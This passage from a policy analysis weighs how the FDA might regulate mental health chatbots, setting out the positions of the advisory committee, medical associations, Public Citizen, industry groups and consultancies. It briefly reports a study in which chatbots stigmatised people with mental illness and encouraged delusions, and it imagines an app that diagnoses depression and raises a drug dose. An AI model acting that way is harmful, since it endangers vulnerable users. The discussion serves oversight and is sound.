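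The medical ethicist Kellie Owens and the advocacy group Generation Patient have called for wider oversight. William Agnew, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who gave evidence to the committee, had co-written a 2025 study in which language models acting as therapists expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking.

The narrow agenda can reasonably be defended. The committee advises on devices, and a specific product gives its members something definite to assess. They would have found it difficult to recommend trial designs for every chatbot that someone might confide in. But the FDA is also responsible for deciding which chatbots are devices, and it could have asked the committee about that boundary.

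According to the FDA Law Blog, the committee noted that users may not know the difference between a regulated device and a wellness product. The blog also describes the FDA's remit as including products that diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition and those that substitute for a mental health professional. Many people could use a general-purpose chatbot as such a substitute even if its maker never suggested it. The discussion paper of August 2026 left open whether a chatbot used this way falls within the FDA's remit.

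### The American Medical Association's request to Congress

On 22 April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on AI and digital health. According to Medical Economics, the AMA argued that current oversight cannot account for software that moves from casual conversation to something like therapy within one session. The AMA wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, and to require FDA review of any that do, even if they carry a disclaimer.

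The prohibition and the review seem to conflict, because a product that Congress had banned outright would not need review. The AMA presumably means to ban only unreviewed products. The AMA writes in its own statement that a tool that crosses into diagnosis or treatment should meet the same standards as any medical device.

Under current law, what software does is only evidence of what its maker intended. The AMA's proposal would make it enough to trigger review, regardless of intent. The association also wants Congress to direct the FDA to clarify which AI tools count as general wellness, according to Healthcare Dive.

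Several of its other requests do not depend on whether a chatbot is a device. They include systems to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people for help, reporting of serious incidents, and a ban on advertising to minors in mental health chatbots. Congress could adopt these without settling the argument about intended use, and they would protect people who use chatbots the FDA never reviews.

### The case against regulation, and the Therabot trial

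Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues against regulating mental health chatbots as medical devices, because they offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and help with reframing thoughts, and their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat anything. Slingshot AI, for example, told the FDA that its chatbot Ash is for general wellness. Reason accepts regulation of apps such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx, which their makers market as treatments, but objects to extending it to cheap products that people can use at any hour while therapists are in short supply.

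Cost is a real concern, though the $11,423 annual registration fee that Reason cites is probably a small part of it. Clinical studies and continuing reports would cost far more, and would hurt a small developer much more than OpenAI. The argument about access is stronger, because some people would have no help at all if a rule removed their chatbot.

Reason then cites evidence that weakens its own argument. It reports that Therabot, the chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth, reduced depressive symptoms by 51%. The team's randomised trial, published in 2025, enrolled 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited, and researchers monitored the conversations for safety. The trial tested Therabot as a treatment, so if it supports these products at all, it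 does so by showing that a chatbot can provide treatment, which Reason denies that chatbots do.

The percentage also overstates Therabot's effect, because it measures how much users with depression improved from the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list improved too, though by less. Comparison with a waiting list cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention or of expecting to improve. The trial provides little evidence about Ash or ChatGPT because the team built Therabot specifically for therapy.

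The study by Ash's developers fits Reason's argument better. They found that 72% of users felt less lonely after ten weeks and 75% felt more socially supported, which are plausible wellness outcomes. But Reason mentions no comparison group, so some of these users might have improved without Ash.

Reason could reply that a health benefit does not make something a medical device. Exercise can relieve depression, but gyms are not expected to seek FDA authorisation. This is a good reply, and it explains why the law considers the purpose for which a company offers its product. But it protects a company only while the company avoids claiming to treat a condition. A company that advertised its chatbot with Therabot's 51% figure would be offering a treatment for depression.

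### From small talk to advice on depression

Suppose a company sells a companion app for "conversation and everyday stress", with a notice that it does not diagnose or treat any condition. A man chats with it about football and mentions that he sleeps badly, and the app suggests a regular bedtime. He then says he has felt hopeless for a month, and the app tells him he has depression and sets out a programme of activities to treat it. When he mentions his antidepressant, it recommends a higher dose.

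| What the app does | Judged by the maker's claims | Judged by what the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about football | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests a regular bedtime | Wellness | Wellness |
| Tells him he has depression | Wellness, since the claims are the same | Diagnosis |
| Sets out a programme to treat it | Wellness | Treatment |
| Recommends a higher dose | Wellness | Treatment, with a direct risk of harm |

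The decision support exclusion does not apply, because the app is advising a patient. Current law falls somewhere between the two columns, because the company's claims are not the only evidence of intent. One conversation would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the company's records showed thousands of similar conversations and the company had done nothing about them, and stronger still if it had deliberately built the treatment programme into the app.

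The app would meet the AMA's trigger when it gave a diagnosis, but premarket review happens before any such conversation takes place. The FDA would have to estimate from tests how often the app would give a diagnosis or treatment advice. If the app held a million conversations a week and one in a thousand included treatment advice, that would be 1,000 cases a week. A rule triggered by a single case might cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot. A more lenient rule would need a threshold, which Congress or the FDA would have to choose.

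The company could instead block the subject of depression, but an app that stops responding when someone feels hopeless may also do harm. The app would do better to refer that person to a doctor or a crisis line. The FDA's wellness policy allows a wearable to suggest seeing a professional, provided it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people because they will not know why they should go. Under the same rule, the companion app could advise the man to see a doctor but not tell him he might be depressed.

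## Reasonable assurance: how much evidence before sale and how much after

A company that openly offers a chatbot as a treatment for depression must meet the standard of reasonable assurance, because it cannot rely on the exclusions. Critics disagree about how much evidence that standard should require. In November 2025 the FDA asked its committee to consider several versions of such a product, each riskier than the last.

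### The hypothetical depression chatbot

In the FDA's scenario, an adult with major depression sometimes becomes tearful under stress. The patient does not want to see a therapist but will try treatment at home, so a doctor prescribes software in which a language model imitates a therapist in conversation. The device is for people aged 22 and over who are not already in therapy. This was the most cautious version on the agenda, but Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported a range of opinions even about this one.

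The hoped-for benefits went beyond access to therapy. Thomas Maddox of BJC HealthCare expected the chatbot to help research by producing detailed records of counselling sessions, which nobody routinely collects. Other members asked who would own the conversations. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted regular reports on how his patient was doing, because he would feel as obligated as if he had prescribed a drug.

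John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, asked what a trial should compare the chatbot with. He suggested a medication, going for a walk, or a chatbot that talks about something other than health. The choice could easily decide the result. Comparison with the non-health chatbot would show how much of the benefit comes from attention alone, while a medication would show whether patients should prefer the chatbot to an existing treatment. The Therabot trial compared its chatbot with a waiting list, so it shows neither. A comparison with no treatment is still fairly relevant for a patient who refuses therapy, because no treatment may be the real alternative. It is less relevant to an over-the-counter product, since some buyers would otherwise have seen a doctor.

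Torous also wanted regulators to assume the worst case for each chatbot until its maker proves otherwise. Members were stricter still about over-the-counter sale, for which they wanted randomised trials by researchers independent of the developer and evidence from several years of use. Ray Dorsey of the Atria Health and Research Institute asked for safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands would use the product.

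Simple arithmetic supports Dorsey. If nobody in a trial suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of participants (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After a trial with 100 chatbot users and no such harm, the rate could still be about 3%, or 9,000 people if 300,000 use the product. With 3,000 users in the trial, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 300 people. But during a study lasting several years, the supplier might withdraw the model that the researchers started with.

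Members also doubted that an over-the-counter chatbot could make the diagnosis. Goodman said that diagnosing depression is hard even for experienced clinicians, and he would exclude people with suicidal thoughts. A doctor can screen them out before prescribing, but an over-the-counter app would have to rely on users to answer its questions honestly.

The last version was for patients aged 21 and younger, a group that includes many university students. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said Ami Bhatt, the chair. She mentioned fear, differences among children and their sometimes unpredictable relationships with caregivers, but also called young people's lack of access to care "incredibly unfair". Chevon Rariy of Visana Health said there were no data on such a device in children and asked for "a very high bar". Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America wanted an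 age-appropriate version that switched itself off after a set time, with a clinician monitoring the conversations. These conditions are sensible, but a developer could not design a trial from them without also knowing how many children to study, for how long and what to compare the device with.

### What the psychological and psychiatric associations want

*Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) describes more general advice that two professional associations gave the committee. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association expects that there will eventually be FDA-regulated mental health chatbots. She was concerned that people use these products differently from how companies market them. She cited a survey in which 48.7% of respondents with a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support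 within the past year. Her association wants stronger evidence before sale and stronger monitoring afterwards. It also wants a public register of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate. The register would be cheap and would not require any company to run a new study.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that there was no high-quality evidence that current generative models are effective in mental health care. This slightly understates the evidence from the Therabot trial, but that trial used a waiting list as its control, which supports her request for larger studies with appropriate controls. Her association would restrict high-risk models for now and require clinicians to oversee them. It also wants every AI tool to carry a standard label that includes its approved uses, validation studies, training data and limitations.

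### The case for a stricter route

Public Citizen asked for more than either association. In his *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health* (2024), Robert Steinbrook, the group's health research director, proposed that the FDA presume generative AI-enabled devices, including consumer health tools, to be Class III. Failing that, he wanted the FDA to create a new, more stringent premarket route for devices outside Class III. After sale, makers would have to monitor safety and performance and notify users if a device did not work as intended. The FDA would have procedures for promptly removing unsafe devices.

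Steinbrook also wants the FDA to suspend companies that repeatedly break its rules and to refer wrongdoing to the Department of Justice. Companies that knowingly conceal harms would face criminal prosecution, as would the senior officers responsible.

The presumption would change less than it seems to, because US law already places a new type of device in Class III until the FDA reclassifies it, usually through the De Novo route. Steinbrook's proposal would matter most for a device whose maker could otherwise cite an older product, such as a therapy app without generative AI, and file a 510(k). The proposal's weakness is that it classifies devices by technology instead of risk. An app that recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy would start in the same class as one that treats depression, and its maker would have to argue for a lower class.

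The penalties have a stronger justification. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" about their devices. If so, the agency will need a way to deter companies from leaving out bad news.

### Industry's case for flexibility

Nearly everyone who writes to the FDA asks for oversight based on risk, including AdvaMed, the American Medical Association and the telehealth lobby ATA Action, in an October 2026 letter reported by Targeted News Service. They can all agree because the phrase doesn't specify who measures the risk or what follows from the measurement.

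AdvaMed would decide case by case. According to Al-Faruque, it warned the FDA against a single model for labels because some products need more nuance or explanation of context. This conflicts, though probably only slightly, with the standard label that the American Psychiatric Association wants, because every label could have the same headings with different content under them. A doctor comparing two depression chatbots would benefit from finding the validation studies in the same place on both.

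AdvaMed objected that outside testing laboratories would duplicate the FDA's work and lack context. That objection is more pressing now that the FDA, according to Arnold & Porter, is considering whether independent third parties could maintain test datasets, run parts of a competency assessment or judge the results. Outside testers would duplicate less if the FDA used their results in place of its own. They would also partly meet the committee's demand for evidence that does not come from the developer.

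The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) directs most of its criticism at the risk grid. It fears "sharp discontinuities", where a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to a much heavier burden. Companies would then design products around the boundary instead of the risk. Goodman's wish to limit over-the-counter treatment to mild depression shows how this could happen. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, a score of 9 is mild and 10 is moderate. A company could write "mild depression" on the label and sell the same chatbot to people with mild or moderate depression.

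The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. That is possible for the size of a study or the frequency of monitoring, but some decisions are yes or no, such as whether the FDA requires a randomised trial or puts a device in Class III. The objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine that the Chamber also requests would help more, because companies would at least know where the thresholds were.

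The Chamber also objects to presuming that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It would judge risk by how the software's output leads to a clinical action and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. Information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment is less risky than advice to change a dose immediately. This approach is reasonable, but the depression chatbot would still count as high risk under it, because nobody reviews the chatbot's output before it reaches the patient.

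Covington complains that the grid is tied neither to the device classes nor to levels of evidence, but the Chamber does not want it tied to the classes at all and warns against "a de facto new classification system". The two positions are compatible if the FDA uses the grid to set the amount of evidence and leaves the class to existing law. The FDA would still have to publish those amounts, which it has not yet done.

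The grid is also hard to apply to therapy chatbots. It separates information from action, which suits software that recommends or orders a treatment, but in talk therapy the conversation is the treatment. One reviewer might therefore score the depression chatbot as giving information and another as acting autonomously.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

Innolitics, a consultancy, is the most enthusiastic supporter of the FDA's idea to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, months before launch, and that the company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring, it says, follows the product people are using and can find failures nobody predicted. It concludes that companies would save money and the FDA would receive more evidence.

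This is partly right, because no affordable trial can rule out rare harms, as the arithmetic above shows, and a study completed before launch cannot detect a later change in the model. But if monitoring found that users were getting better, that would not establish that the chatbot had helped them, because depression often improves without treatment. Establishing that takes a comparison group, which is harder to recruit once anyone can get the product.

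Lenz points to existing FDA guidance under which postmarket data may allow the agency to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain. For a depression chatbot, this would defer the question of effectiveness, which monitoring is least suited to establishing. Relying on postmarket data makes more sense for rare harms and for drift. Lenz has found the FDA's device center reluctant to rely on such data in place of premarket evidence, but suggests that if it does so for generative AI, it might do the same for other types of device.

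Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward also suits the prescription version better than the over-the-counter one, which worried the committee more and would be harder to monitor. Goodman would see his patient again and could notice that the treatment was failing. Someone who bought the chatbot and got worse might stop opening it, and the company would record only that a customer had left.

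According to 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, the American Hospital Association suggests that companies could get faster clearance if they submit detailed monitoring plans, and it wants the closest monitoring for the riskiest devices. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, responded to an earlier FDA request about real-world performance. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), which the association says limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at one time.

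The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, appears to oppose accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more after. Targeted News Service reported in November 2026 that the coalition had urged the FDA both to keep rigorous premarket review and to strengthen postmarket surveillance.

AdvaMed may oppose stricter monitoring after sale. MedTech Dive reported its view that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring could undermine both patient safety and innovation, and that the existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms. If the FDA relaxed its demands before sale and also left monitoring mostly to each company's judgement, it would probably end up with less evidence overall. AdvaMed stated its view before the discussion paper appeared, however, and might accept stricter monitoring in exchange for easier premarket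 review.

Someone would also have to read the conversations. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. Innolitics suggests having people label, say, 1,000 of 10,000 reports and then training a language model to judge the rest. That would make large-scale monitoring much cheaper. But the model might overlook the same veiled references to suicide that the chatbot missed, so people would have to keep checking a sample of the conversations it had passed.

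Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results, so Steinbrook's removal procedures matter a great deal if the FDA accepts monitoring in place of some evidence before sale. A company could agree before sale to suspend its chatbot if the chatbot missed more than a certain share of suicidal statements. The FDA has not settled whether its existing powers cover its postmarket ideas. Until it does, it risks giving up evidence it can certainly require and relying on monitoring it may be unable to enforce.

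The agency has already gone further than this in the TEMPO pilot, where products reach patients without premarket authorisation. Limbic's telephone therapy agent is similar to the FDA's hypothetical chatbot. The pilot could show how often such a product fails in ordinary use. It will show much less about whether the therapy works unless Limbic compares its patients with similar people who do not use the agent.

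Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it needs, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The device center has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as under construction.

### Who answers for failures

The FDA has asked how to divide the work of monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. The consumer electronics lobby CTA notes that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools once a health care organisation has adopted them. It wants industry and government to develop these protocols together, without burdensome mandates.

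Doctors want developers to take more responsibility. Trainum argued, in Craven's account, that physicians bear the greatest liability risk without further regulation, and that regulators must shift responsibility back to developers before the tools go on sale. The provider groups that Vaidya described in October 2026 took the same position. Kellie Owens, the medical ethicist, considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but she told MedTech Dive, "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Academic centres like hers already do much of this, but the American Hospital Association warns that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to do it.

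These groups use "responsibility" for several different duties. The FDA can require manufacturers, at least to some extent, to monitor a device's performance and report harms. Courts applying state law mostly decide who pays when a patient is injured. A letter to the FDA cannot relieve a doctor of malpractice liability, though better reports from the manufacturer might help the doctor avoid the mistake.

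The site-by-site validation that the American College of Radiology wants works for software that reads scans in a hospital, but patients use the depression chatbot at home. Only the company can see all the conversations, so Goodman could not monitor his patient's treatment unless the company sent him reports. With the over-the-counter version, no hospital or prescribing doctor shares the blame, and nobody outside the company is there to notice its mistakes.

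### What each camp would require of the chatbot

Only the committee members were answering questions about this particular chatbot. The other entries in the table are inferences from each group's general position.

| Group | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | An agreed comparator and measured risks; for over-the-counter sale, independent randomised trials and years of safety data | Reports to the prescriber and a way to reach a human |
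| American Psychiatric Association | Larger controlled studies and a standard label | Clinical oversight and a watch for unintended consequences |
| Public Citizen | Full premarket approval, or a new and stricter route | Monitoring, notice to users, prompt removal and penalties |
| AdvaMed and the Chamber of Commerce | Evidence in proportion to risk, through existing routes | Monitoring in proportion to risk, under existing quality rules where possible |
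| American Hospital Association | An existing route, perhaps faster with a detailed monitoring plan | Close monitoring, with help for small hospitals |
| Innolitics | A lighter package of evidence | Continuous, largely automated testing |

The main dispute over the prescription version would be whether to require a randomised trial before sale. Under its own principles, the Chamber would find it hard to oppose one, because untreated depression can end in suicide and no clinician reviews what the chatbot tells the patient. Innolitics has a better argument for a smaller trial than for none, since monitoring after sale could look for the rare harms that even a large trial would miss.

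The over-the-counter version is a harder case. Independent trials would keep it off the market for years, and in the meantime many of the people it was meant for would confide in consumer chatbots that the FDA has never reviewed. That is a real drawback of strict standards, but a weak reason to authorise a treatment on thin evidence, because buyers would reasonably take the FDA's authorisation to mean that the treatment works.
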